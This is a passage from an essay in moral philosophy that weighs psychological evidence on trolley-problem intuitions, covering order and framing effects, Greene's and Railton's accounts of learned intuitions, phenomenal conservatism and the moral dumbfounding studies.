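Order effects come closer to Mara's case, since researchers have often studied them with trolley problems. Liao and colleagues asked participants about Thomson's loop variant after a different trolley case. According to Demaree-Cotton's review, 34 per cent of those who first read the switch case denied that turning the trolley in the loop was permissible, compared with 56 per cent of those who first read the footbridge case. Mara used her verdict on the loop to reject the idea that pushing is wrong because it uses the man as a tool, so if the order of the cases influenced that verdict, it also influenced her reflection.

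Order affects the switch verdict much more than the footbridge verdict. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94 per cent of participants accepted turning the trolley when they read the switch case first, and 78 per cent when they read it after the footbridge case. Acceptance of pushing the man was 46 per cent in one order and 48 per cent in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues found a bigger shift for the switch, with 32 per cent saying that the agent should not turn the trolley in one order and 68 per cent in the other, though only 25 people were in each order. They too found no significant change for the footbridge. A debunking argument based on order effects would therefore count more against the switch verdict, which consequentialists like, than against the footbridge verdict, which they want to discredit.

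An order effect may not always be a mistake. Someone who has just thought about the footbridge case may notice that the workman on the side track has not agreed to die either. Her harsher verdict on the switch case would then reflect something she had learned, and people who read the switch case first would have answered before they had the chance to learn it. To rule this out, researchers would have to let participants revise both answers after reading both cases. If the answers still depended on the order, learning could not explain the difference, because everyone would have the same information.

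*Moral preference reversals* describes six studies with 719 participants. When people evaluated the acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they evaluated the acts together, they rated the indirect killing as worse. The reversal occurred even when the same people made both kinds of evaluation. This is evidence against the idea that reversals are always rare. But seeing the acts side by side makes the difference in lives saved easier to notice, and that difference is surely relevant. A person can also change her mind about which act is worse and still think both are wrong.

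### Disgust, smells and foreign languages

Some psychologists reported that nearby bad smells or cleaning products could affect people's moral judgments. If so, Mara's disapproval might depend on an unpleasant odour unrelated to the trolley. Researchers call this kind of disgust incidental, because the act being judged doesn't cause it.

The evidence that incidental disgust affects moral judgment has become much weaker. Kumar and May cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found a small effect, and no significant effect once they corrected for publication bias. Even the positive results were shifts in ratings, not reversals. In Kumar and May's example, a control group rates an act 5 out of 100 for wrongness and a disgusted group rates it 15, so both groups think there is little or nothing wrong with it.

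Priming experiments, which try to change behaviour with subtle cues, have generally replicated poorly. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts their "truly spectacular replication failures" with framing effects, which still seem robust, and argues against treating the two as evidence for a single view of the mind as unstable.

Presenting a dilemma in a foreign language has a more consistent effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found that people gave more utilitarian answers in a foreign language than in their own. The effect was small, at 0.23 on a measure similar to *d*. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, and the team found no overall effect for impersonal ones. So the footbridge verdict is fairly stable when the order of cases changes but less stable when the language does.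 This does not show which answer is distorted, because a foreign language might weaken an irrational aversion or might make it harder to appreciate what is wrong with the act.

### Kumar and May's dilemma

Kumar and May think all debunking arguments aimed at large classes of moral belief face the same dilemma. A debunker must identify a process that is the main basis of the beliefs and show that it is defective. But the major influences on these beliefs are not clearly defective, and the clearly defective ones tend to have only a small effect.

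Kumar and May think evolution and personal force fall on the second side of the dilemma, as influences that are substantial but not obviously irrelevant to morality. Evolution may have greatly influenced our concern for fairness and for other people's suffering, but those concerns look morally relevant. They compare evolution to a parent whose anger teaches a child right from wrong. Anger seems to have nothing to do with moral truth, but if the parent gets angry at lying, stealing and assault, the child may still learn something true. Street would object that this takes for granted the moral beliefs whose origin is in question. Kumar and May reply that a debunker also has to assume something about morality before she can say that evolution missed the moral truth, and they allow that evolution may pose a special problem for the kind of realism Street attacks. They agree that personal force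 is morally irrelevant, but say it affects our judgments much only when combined with intention and action, which are not obviously irrelevant.

Incidental disgust fits the first side of the dilemma because it is clearly irrelevant to whether an act is wrong and hardly changes anyone's verdict. Disgust at the act itself can influence verdicts much more, but it may be a response to something morally relevant, such as the act's cruelty.

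The dilemma works less well against framing effects. Kumar and May rely partly on Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80 per cent, which is only an upper limit on stability. In the disease problem, the wording changed support for the certain programme by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the participants would have answered differently under the other wording. That influence is major and appears to be defective. Kumar and May can reply that few moral beliefs are like this. They allow that framing may reverse some unconfident verdicts about tricky dilemmas, but they know of no evidence that it could make someone approve of poisoning an innocent co-worker. This reply defends most everyday moral beliefs, but it much less clearly defends the verdicts on unusual cases that philosophers use to test their theories.

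Several minor influences might also add up to a major one. Suppose that wording, order and language each had an independent 20 per cent chance of determining a verdict. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and says that nobody has done the research needed to assess it. *The affect of negativity* (2021) found that wording effects were just as large in a foreign language as in participants' own, although the foreign language did change their answers about the footbridge case. This is a small piece of evidence that wording and language work at least partly separately.

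An influence that doesn't change a person's verdict may still change how strongly they feel about it. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this is a problem for moral philosophy in itself. When Mara weighed the man's rights against five lives, her verdict depended partly on how strong each consideration seemed to her. If the wording made his rights seem a slightly weaker consideration, it could have changed her final verdict without reversing any of the intuitions she started from.

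### Does reflection remove these effects?

If careful thought removed framing effects, those effects would count against Mara's first verdict but not her second. Many philosophers have hoped for something like this. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)* explains that they responded to the early experiments with the "expertise defence", which says that findings about untrained people do not carry over to philosophers.

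Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Order even seemed to affect the principles the philosophers endorsed. Of those who first read cases of harm as a side effect, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who first read cases of harm as a means. Some of them may have been adjusting their principles to fit verdicts that depended on the order of the cases.

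A second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave some participants more opportunity to reflect. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and either a case of pushing a man or one of dropping him through a trapdoor, and then answered two questions like the disease problem. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question.

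These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects were no smaller. Across the whole sample, the average badness rating for turning the trolley was 3.2 out of 7 when the switch case came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). These averages fall on either side of the neutral point of 4, so the order probably reversed some verdicts. The corresponding ratings for pushing were 5.5 and 5.2 (*d* = 0.18), both clearly on the bad side.

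Wording also affected the philosophers' answers. In the first disaster problem they read, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the question was about deaths, compared with 32 per cent when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected. These subgroups were smaller, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of expertise, but it found no sign of a large one.

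The philosophers may have interpreted the two wordings differently rather than made a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which could make it rational to choose the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. If participants read the numbers this way, the wording should have had the same effect in the second problem they saw. Instead, their answers moved towards those that people gave to the opposite wording, as if the first problem were still influencing them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact, but they accept that some other interpretation might make the effects rational.

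The reflection group, however, rated pushing and dropping the man as worse than the control group did, and 39 per cent of them gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the controls. Encouraging people to think therefore made them more likely to distinguish between the cases, whereas Mara's reflection led her to treat them alike.

The evidence about principles is mixed. This time the order of the cases had no significant effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. But the cases they had read did affect their views about whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Most said that whether harm is personal makes no moral difference, which is close to Greene's premise about personal force. Oddly, 32 per cent of those who had read about dropping the man said that personal harm was better, compared with 22 per cent of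 those who had read about pushing him. So context can affect general moral judgments too.

Fifteen seconds is much less than Mara's hour, and longer reflection might have reduced the effects. However, many of these philosophers had already studied the trolley problem, and 40 per cent said they had a stable opinion about it. If extended thought reliably protected people from order effects, it should have protected these philosophers most.

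Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might work better than telling people to reflect. A weather forecaster can learn from feedback because she finds out the next day whether it rained. Mara has no comparable way to find out whether she was right about the footbridge, but someone could point out that she gave a different answer when the same question was reworded.

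## Defences of intuitions as evidence

Anyone who tells Mara to distrust her answers because they change with the wording is relying on another intuition, that wording makes no moral difference, so it is hard to distrust all intuitions consistently. Philosophers have defended intuitions in two independent ways. The first is that it is reasonable to believe what seems true until there is a reason to doubt it. The second is that experience trains our moral intuitions, much as it trains a chess player's sense of a good move, so a quick verdict can draw on information the person cannot put into words.

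### Believing what seems true

The philosopher Michael Huemer calls his version of the first defence phenomenal conservatism. Its central principle is that if it seems to a person that p, she has at least some justification for believing p unless she has a defeater. A defeater can be evidence against p or a reason to stop treating the appearance as evidence.

The principle applies to sight and memory as well as intuition. If Mara seems to see a cup on the table, she can reasonably believe a cup is there without first proving her eyes are reliable. If she then learns that she has taken a drug that makes people see cups, she has an undercutting defeater. Huemer thinks that moral intuitions are also appearances, so Mara can reasonably trust them too unless she has a defeater.

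Shelly Kagan takes a similar view in *Answering Moral Skepticism* (2023), in passages that Butterfill discusses in his lecture slides *Theoretical Objections to Greene's Argument*. According to Kagan, a person is justified in believing an intuition until she finds a reason to reject it, and she may never find one. She can confirm it by checking whether it fits her other intuitions. Kagan adds that a moral sceptic has to show that something is especially wrong with moral intuitions, since we rely on intuitions about other subjects too.

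The main argument for this approach is that Mara could never trust any faculty if she first had to prove it reliable. To prove it, she would have to use that faculty or another one, which she would also have to prove reliable first. For example, an optician can test her eyes, but she has to read or hear the results.

A common objection is that the principle also protects prejudice. Suppose it seems to a man that foreigners' suffering matters less than his compatriots'. If he has never noticed a reason to doubt this, phenomenal conservatism gives him some justification for believing it. Huemer can answer that the justification may be slight, and that the man would soon find defeaters if he looked for them. For example, he might notice that foreigners feel the same way about his suffering. This is a fair reply, but almost any sincere conviction still starts with some justification, so having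 some does little to distinguish good intuitions from bad ones.

### Does rejecting all intuitions defeat itself?

Huemer also argues that people who reject phenomenal conservatism undermine their own position. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone claims that the way things seem never justifies a belief.
2. He accepts this claim because of an argument whose premises seem true to him.
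3. If the claim is correct, the fact that the premises seem true does not justify him in believing them.
4. So if the claim is correct, he is not justified in believing it.

Someone who rejects only intuitions, and still trusts his eyes and memory, has a similar problem. He might say that intuitions deserve no weight because nobody can check them independently. This assumes that sources we cannot check deserve no weight, which he believes because it seems right to him when he thinks about it, not because he has observed it. He is therefore relying on an intuition.

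This does not prove the sceptic's claim false, since a claim can be true even if nobody could be justified in believing it. The sceptic can also borrow premises he does not accept. If people who trust their intuitions find that these together imply that intuitions are unreliable, they have a problem whatever the sceptic believes.

The argument is weaker against someone who rejects only moral intuitions, because they can rely on non-moral premises. Butterfill discusses such a case against moral intuitions, adapted from Greene. Its main premises are that fast mental processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, that philosophers depend on fast processes whenever they use a premise they have not inferred from anything, and that the cases and principles they discuss involve unfamiliar situations. It follows that philosophers who want moral knowledge cannot start from verdicts on particular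 cases or from debatable principles. None of the premises is a moral judgment, so Butterfill thinks the argument avoids Rini's regress. It would avoid self-defeat for the same reason, if intuitions about knowledge are more reliable than intuitions about right and wrong.

Greene doesn't reject all moral intuitions. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) acknowledges that every moral judgment ultimately depends on some basic evaluation, such as that happiness is good. He distrusts intuitions about specific actions, which Sidgwick called "perceptual", and about kinds of action, which Sidgwick called "dogmatic", but keeps the more abstract ones that Sidgwick called "philosophical". It is consistent to accept some intuitions and reject others for a stated reason.

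The self-defeat argument is therefore a good reason to give intuitions some initial weight, but it does not protect any particular intuition from a debunking argument against it. Once Mara knew about her neighbour's old leaflet, it would not have helped to point out that people have to trust testimony in general.

In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer argues that intuitionists should reject many common moral intuitions because of what we know about the factors that distort them. He usually prefers abstract, formal intuitions, such as the intuition that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. He expects this approach to lead to moral conclusions far from common sense, so phenomenal conservatism does not necessarily support conventional moral views.

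On Kagan's view, Mara could look to her other intuitions to support her first verdict. She probably thinks that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, which fits well with her verdict that she may not push the man. But this adds little support if both intuitions come from the same reaction to violence. Similarly, if three neighbours tell her that the library is open after reading the same leaflet, she has hardly more evidence than if one had told her. Her belief that five deaths are worse than one also has some initial weight, so she needs something besides phenomenal conservatism to choose between her verdicts.

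### Railton on learned intuitions

The second defence offers a positive reason to think that some intuitions are reliable. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) cites research suggesting that the affective system, which produces feelings such as attraction and aversion, is a flexible learning system. He opposes the view that moral intuitions come from fast, automatic, "button-pushing" emotional responses.

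On this account, when a person acts or watches someone else act, she has some expectation of the result. If the result is better or worse than she expected, her feelings about that sort of act change accordingly. After thousands of such experiences, her feelings reflect details she may never have consciously noticed. In a new situation, she can also imagine what an act would lead to and how it would affect other people, and react to what she imagines. Her reaction may take only a moment and still draw on more evidence than she could list.

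Greene recounts Railton's main example, a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented strong evidence in her usual detached style, but she senses that she is not reaching the jury. When the feeling persists, she abandons that style, speaks from the heart and wins the case. Years of dealing with people have taught her to recognise when an audience is unconvinced, although she could not say exactly what she is recognising. She also spends much of the trial thinking about what her feeling means, rather than obeying it automatically. Expert chess players similarly see at once that some moves are good, and do not consider the bad moves that tempt weaker players.

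Railton uses this account to reinterpret a well-known experiment. Haidt told people about Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, using several forms of birth control, and whose relationship does not suffer. Most people condemned them and kept doing so even when they could not give a coherent justification, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding". Railton argues that people could have had good grounds for the condemnation, because the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. An act can be reckless even if it turns out well, and people may sense this without being able to explain it.

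This is a good reply to the view that people who can't state their reasons have none. But it shows only that a sensible reason was available, not that people were responding to it. It also supports a narrower verdict than many people gave, because the siblings could have been foolish to take the risk without their act being wrong in itself.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that surprisingly sophisticated mechanisms produce our moral intuitions, but argues that philosophers still cannot appeal to an intuition without giving reasons to trust it. Huemer would deny that they need such reasons in advance. Railton's defence does not need Huemer's principle, but without it someone must show that the learning process had the right material to learn from.

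### Greene's camera

Greene's main reply to defences like Railton's is the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. It appears in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene 2014), where he argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism.

He compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. In remarks published by Edge, he explains that the automatic settings are efficient and work well most of the time. The manual mode is slow and leaves room for mistakes, but a photographer can use it for new kinds of problems.

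Automatic responses need information to work well, and Greene knows of only three ways they can get it. A fear of snakes may come from our genes, a fear of guns from our culture, and a fear of hot stoves from having touched one. He calls a problem unfamiliar if we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" with it. He argues that good instincts about such a problem would be a miracle, so we should rely less on instinct and more on conscious reasoning.

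Singer treats an intuition's evolutionary origin as a reason to distrust it. Greene sees evolution as one way an intuition can acquire useful information, as an inherited fear of snakes does. For him, the question is whether that information suits the present problem.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out how Greene gets from this principle to consequentialism:

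1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.
2. We ought to rely less on automatic responses, and more on conscious reasoning, when a moral problem is unfamiliar.
3. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the non-moral facts.
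4. The footbridge case and many important public controversies are unfamiliar by these standards.
5. So in these cases we should be more suspicious of deontological judgments than of consequentialist ones.

### Greene's reply to Railton

In a 2017 paper, Greene responds to Railton and agrees with much of what he says. Greene had earlier suggested that evolution gave us a specific emotional response to personal violence. He now thinks that learning plays the dominant role in producing people's verdicts on trolley cases, and that any genetic influence probably acts on more general mental systems. But he denies that this does much to vindicate the verdicts. Learning produces good intuitions only if it draws on a representative set of cases and on feedback that matches the values of whoever will rely on them. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean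 but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba, and an instructor who doesn't know which fish are worth catching can't teach her that.

Greene also distinguishes between two kinds of learning. A model-based learner builds up a picture of what leads to what, as a rat does when it forms a map of a maze, and chooses actions by working out their consequences. A model-free learner attaches positive or negative values directly to actions, according to how well they have turned out before. The simplest rule for doing this is

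new value = old value + *a* × (outcome − old value),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast the learner changes.

Suppose that *a* is 0.1, that shoving people starts with a value of 0, and that each experience of it has an outcome of −10. Its value is −1 after one experience, −1.9 after two and about −8.8 after twenty. If someone then tells the learner that one particular shove would save five lives, the stored value stays the same, because only further experience can change it.

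Some rats behave this way. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing. It has learned to value pressing the lever whether or not it wants the food.

Greene thinks our reaction to the footbridge case has a similar explanation. We learn from our own and other people's experience that violent acts hurt their victims and bring punishment, so we come to find them aversive. This serves us well in ordinary life, but in the footbridge case violence has the best available consequences. Our feelings were formed under conditions that the case reverses, so Greene concludes they are no guide to it. He also does not expect long deliberation to correct them automatically, because a bad intuition that is strong enough can dominate however long a person thinks.

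He accepts that the learning can be flexible and adds that people's automatic settings keep changing, so a better comparison would be a smart camera that adjusts its settings based on which photographs the owner keeps. But when taking a photograph, the owner still has to use the camera's current settings. Similarly, Mara can overrule her horror at pushing the man, but she cannot make it disappear.

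A case from Railton counts against the idea that a fixed aversion to pushing settles the verdict. You can save yourself and a busload of people by pushing an innocent person into a terrorist who is about to board with a bomb. The innocent person and the terrorist will both die. In Railton's informal surveys, most people approve, even though the act is intentional, violent and kills someone innocent. This suggests that people are responding to more than the push. Greene answers that the push may still trigger a negative response that the context makes easy to override. Because the case also involves self-defence and an attacker, it can't show which features of the context matter.

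Another problem for Greene is that his argument depends on what the aversion to violence is supposed to detect. If violence is wrong only because it usually has bad consequences, the aversion is misleading in the footbridge case, where violence has better consequences than refraining. But if violence is often wrong because it uses people without their consent, the aversion still detects what it should. Like the victim of an ordinary assault, the man on the bridge has not consented. Greene describes moral feelings as approximations of something else, but he needs a moral argument to show that they track good consequences.

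### Which problems are unfamiliar?

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, doubts that anyone can define "unfamiliar" so that it sorts moral problems the way Greene needs. He argues that an unfamiliar problem can't be defined as one for which we have no ready-made responses, because we use some of them on every problem. Greene's example is learning to drive, but a new driver can already judge distances and has usually spent years riding in cars. It can't be defined as a problem that requires any conscious thought either, because every decision differs slightly from earlier ones. Dale rejects drawing the line at some amount of activity in the brain regions associated with reasoning, because most of these regions are also involved in emotion.

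Dale thinks that differences between people are an even greater obstacle. Climate change may be familiar to the daughter of two climate scientists, who has thought about it all her life, but not to her friend, who has barely considered it. People also can't reliably judge their own familiarity with each problem, because they are bad at introspection. He concludes that Greene should abandon the concept.

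That conclusion is too strong. Many useful concepts have no sharp boundary, and Greene only recommends relying *less* on automatic responses, which people can do by degrees. Dale also treats having thought about a problem as a way of becoming familiar with it. The scientists' daughter has heard a great deal about climate change, but she may not have had the chance to learn whether her quick moral reactions to it are right. Greene's definition requires adequate experience, but Dale's examples mostly concern how much of it people have. A harder question for Greene is how we could tell that someone's experience was adequate without already knowing which moral verdicts are correct.

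Butterfill raises a related difficulty in *Cognitive Miracles*, using fast judgments about physical objects. Our ancestors never saw a cartoon, yet people can follow how objects move in the first one they see. Their fast processes use simple principles that are false as physics but give correct predictions in many new situations. The same processes go wrong in other situations that don't look especially strange, such as when an object moves through a curved tube. So the oddness of a situation is a poor guide to whether a fast process can handle it. We need to know how the process works, and Butterfill thinks that in ethics we arguably don't.

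The footbridge case is odd, but *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, another of Butterfill's pages, notes that its components may be familiar. Most people have experienced trust and betrayal, used others or been used, and faced choices with no entirely good option. Perhaps Mara's intuition combines these familiar elements correctly. To be confident of that, we would have to identify the important elements and show that combining them adds nothing new. Butterfill also gives a reason for pessimism. In other subjects, fast processes have characteristic errors that even experts keep making, because greater speed reduces accuracy. Some ordinary-looking moral cases may therefore be unfamiliar in the sense that matters.

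Greene's suggestion that disagreement is a sign of unfamiliarity avoids some of these problems, because we can observe disagreement without knowing how the mind works. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too. More importantly, a disagreement shows at most that one side has gone wrong. Greene says that both parties should then distrust their intuitions, but that distrust gives neither a reason to adopt the other's verdict.

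### Does the principle favour consequentialism?

Lott argues that even if the footbridge case is unfamiliar, Greene's argument does not favour consequentialism. Deontologists also reason, and some of their reasoning supports the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes between means and side effects.

Greene replies that this reasoning is rationalisation, because deontologists start with automatic verdicts and then look for principles that fit them. He cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, which found an order effect on philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine. Their larger second study did not reproduce this effect.

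Lott agrees that saying only that the doctrine summarises our intuitions would be a poor defence of it, but philosophers have offered more than that. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats him as material for a plan, which is especially objectionable in a community of free and equal people, who should not have to serve purposes they cannot share. Ralph Wedgwood argued that an agent is more involved in the consequences she intends than in those she merely foresees, which strengthens the reasons against intending bad ones. Lott does not claim that either defence succeeds. He argues that if one does, the doctrine has support that does not depend on automatic responses to cases, and that if none does, the doctrine is in trouble regardless of what psychologists discover.

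Quinn's argument may still depend indirectly on case intuitions. People may find his ideal of community attractive partly because they recoil from acts like pushing the man. If so, doubts about that reaction would also apply to the ideal. Lott answers, correctly, that no data show that automatic processes shape such arguments throughout, but no data show that they don't, either. The same uncertainty applies to the consequentialist's conviction that more happiness is better than less.

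Step 1 of Greene's argument has also weakened, because most of the consequentialist verdicts in Bago and De Neys's experiments were already people's first answers. If intuitions favour both sides, a principle of relying less on intuition does not clearly favour either. Mara would have to distrust her horror at pushing and also any quick sense that five deaths are too many.

### What could train a moral intuition to be right?

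Butterfill recommends the psychologist Robin Hogarth's rule of trusting an intuition when past experience is representative of the present situation and came with plenty of valid feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, since a player who misjudges a position usually loses. Railton's lawyer does too, because over the years she has seen which speeches persuade juries.

But the skill the lawyer has learned is persuasion. Greene imagines a prosecutor with even better social intuitions, who subtly appeals to the jurors' racial prejudices and gets an innocent man convicted. His intuitions have had as much training as hers, from the same kind of feedback. That feedback doesn't distinguish just verdicts from unjust ones, so a lawyer cannot learn the difference simply by winning.

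Greene thinks that much moral training has this defect. People learn from the approval and disapproval of their own group, so they become good at behaving in ways that the group rewards. This works fairly well for problems within a group, such as theft and lying, because most members benefit when people cooperate. It works much worse for conflicts between groups, where approval tends to reinforce whatever each group already believes. Someone may learn to doubt climate change, for example, because he would lose friends if he believed in it.

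In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman (2015) argues that Greene should go further in defending everyday intuitions. According to Freiman, Greene's own arguments imply that people can meet utilitarian standards only if they accept these intuitions as correct, and not merely useful, in their personal conduct. This would be a practical reason to hold the beliefs, but not evidence that they are true. Similarly, a patient's confidence might help them recover even if the odds don't support it.

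Some moral feedback comes from seeing how actions affect others, rather than from social approval. A child who hits another child sees the other cry, even if every adult present approves of hitting. Since pain matters, this feedback gives the child morally relevant information. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage in a comparable way, through empathy with relatives, friends and colleagues who had come out. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case may be unusual, because gay people are born into every kind of family and so are rarely outsiders to the group that rejects them.

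In both examples, experience teaches people what an act or policy is like for those it affects. That can correct an intuition that depended on ignorance, but it does not by itself show how to weigh one person's suffering against another's, or whether a harm is justified. Physicists can get around the corresponding problem by forming a theory about unfamiliar conditions, working out what it implies about familiar ones, and testing those predictions by observation. In *Theoretical Objections to Greene's Argument*, Butterfill compares physics with ethics and puts only question marks where an equivalent moral test would go.

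One way to avoid the problem is to compare morality with language instead. A child learns grammar from other speakers, and there is no further fact about English grammar that all competent speakers could have missed. If morality were like this, social feedback would be the right training. But then a society whose members all approved of slavery could not be wrong about it, and most people who worry about whether intuitions are reliable will reject this. Butterfill argues that even on this view, philosophers could not rely on their own reactions to a few cases and would need careful experiments to find out what people's intuitions are, as linguists increasingly recognise in their own field.

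### Mara's horror

According to phenomenal conservatism, Mara has some justification for her first verdict even if she does not explain where it came from. The personal-force experiments undermine much of that justification only if she would accept dropping the man through the trapdoor.

Whether training also supports the verdict depends on what she has learned. She has presumably seen people shove each other, and knows how it feels to be pushed around or used. But she has never seen anyone save five lives by killing someone, and neither she nor anyone she learned from has had feedback on whether doing so was right. So her horror may be based on a good understanding of violence but a poor understanding of this choice.

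It also matters what information Mara's horror contains. If the information is that shoving people usually ends badly, it adds nothing here, because the story stipulates that the man will die and the five will live. On a real bridge, the same information could be very valuable. Mara could not be certain that the man's body would stop the trolley, or that the workmen would not jump clear, and a strong reluctance to kill someone on the basis of a hurried calculation would probably prevent more deaths than it caused. But if she has learned to recognise when someone is using a person who has not agreed to it, the stipulations do not make her horror redundant, because pushing the man would still use him in that way, however many people his death would save.

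## Debunking reflection

Mara's second verdict has causes too. She may have spent her hour trying to find out whether pushing the man is wrong, or she may have spent it collecting arguments for an answer she already wanted. A critic who suspects the latter can turn the usual debunking argument against her reasoning:

1. People usually reason about a moral question by looking for arguments that support a verdict they already favour.
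2. Someone who reasons in this way would have found arguments for the opposite verdict if she had favoured that one instead.
3. So the fact that her reasoning supports a verdict is not good evidence that the verdict is correct.

If the argument succeeds, it removes only the support that the reasoning added. Suppose Mara had thought for an hour and come up with five reasons for her original view that pushing is wrong. Her intuition would still count for as much as it did before, but the five reasons should not have made her more confident.

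### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Step 1 draws on Haidt's social intuitionist model, which rejects the view, associated with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, that people reach moral judgments mainly by reasoning. According to the model, a person's verdict normally comes from an intuition, and she looks for arguments afterwards if she needs them. Her arguments may then change other people's minds, though Haidt thinks they do so by triggering new intuitions rather than by force of logic. Her verdict may also sway her friends without any argument, because people tend to agree with those they like.

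Haidt thinks private thought can change a verdict in two ways, both uncommon. A person may override her intuition by reasoning, mostly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. Or she may look at the case from another side, for example by imagining herself in someone else's place, and form a second intuition that competes with the first. Mara may have done either. Haidt expects that someone who overrides a strong intuition will usually state the reasoned verdict but still have the intuition, which would explain why pushing the man still seems wrong to Mara.

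He compares ordinary moral reasoners to lawyers building a case rather than judges looking for the truth. He stresses that his model describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions often has bad results in public policy. Someone could therefore accept his model and conclude that both of Mara's verdicts are poorly supported.

Several of the experiments he cites fit the comparison with lawyers. Students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings that suited them and scrutinised the rest. People who expected to discuss an issue with someone whose views they knew moved their stated attitudes towards that person's. However, the review *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most of the evidence for such bias concerns people's judgments about themselves,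 such as how clever or healthy they are. People have less at stake in a story about a trolley. The review accepts that moral judgments can bias later reasoning even when the reasoner has nothing to gain.

It is often hard to tell whether a person's reason or verdict came first. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. They took the belief to explain the opposition, but Haidt replies that the opposition could equally explain the belief. Because the correlation fits both accounts, researchers have tried taking people's reasons away to see whether they also give up the verdict.

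### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known attempt uses the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once and come to no harm. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) used it to study what they call "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

Their participants were 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Besides the incest story, they heard about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated to the laboratory where she works. The experimenter also asked them to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign a non-binding paper selling him their soul for two dollars. The comparison task was Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected Heinz's dilemma to make people reason and the other tasks to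 produce strong reactions that people could not justify. In each task, the experimenter asked for a verdict and then argued against it.

The share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. About two-thirds still condemned it after the experimenter had challenged their reasons. Participants resorted to statements like "It's just wrong" more often than they did about Heinz, and more often admitted that they could not explain themselves.

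In a follow-up, half the participants had to perform a distracting task at the same time. According to a later summary by Haidt and Björklund, quoted on Butterfill's lecture page *Moral Dumbfounding*, the distraction increased dumbfounding but did not change people's verdicts. Haidt's model predicts this, because interfering with conscious reasoning should affect the reasons people give more than their verdicts. But the original manuscript does not report the follow-up, and the main study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

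### Did participants believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most participants had reasons for their judgments all along. When participants mentioned harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Royzman and his colleagues suspected that participants didn't believe this but felt they couldn't keep saying so without seeming slow or uncooperative.

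In the first study, 24 students rated how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average. But the claim that sex would not damage their relationship scored only 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

The second study imitated the original interview with 28 students. Twenty-one said the act was not OK, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual signs, these students were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that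 they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume that nobody could be harmed.

Some of the reasons the students took back did not depend on that assumption. Twelve students had objected that the siblings *could have* harmed themselves emotionally. This is close to Railton's point that the act was reckless however it turned out, so telling these students that no harm occurred should not have changed their minds.

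In the third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. Only 14 both believed that the siblings' act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody is harmed. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. When interviewers pointed out the conflict, one withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

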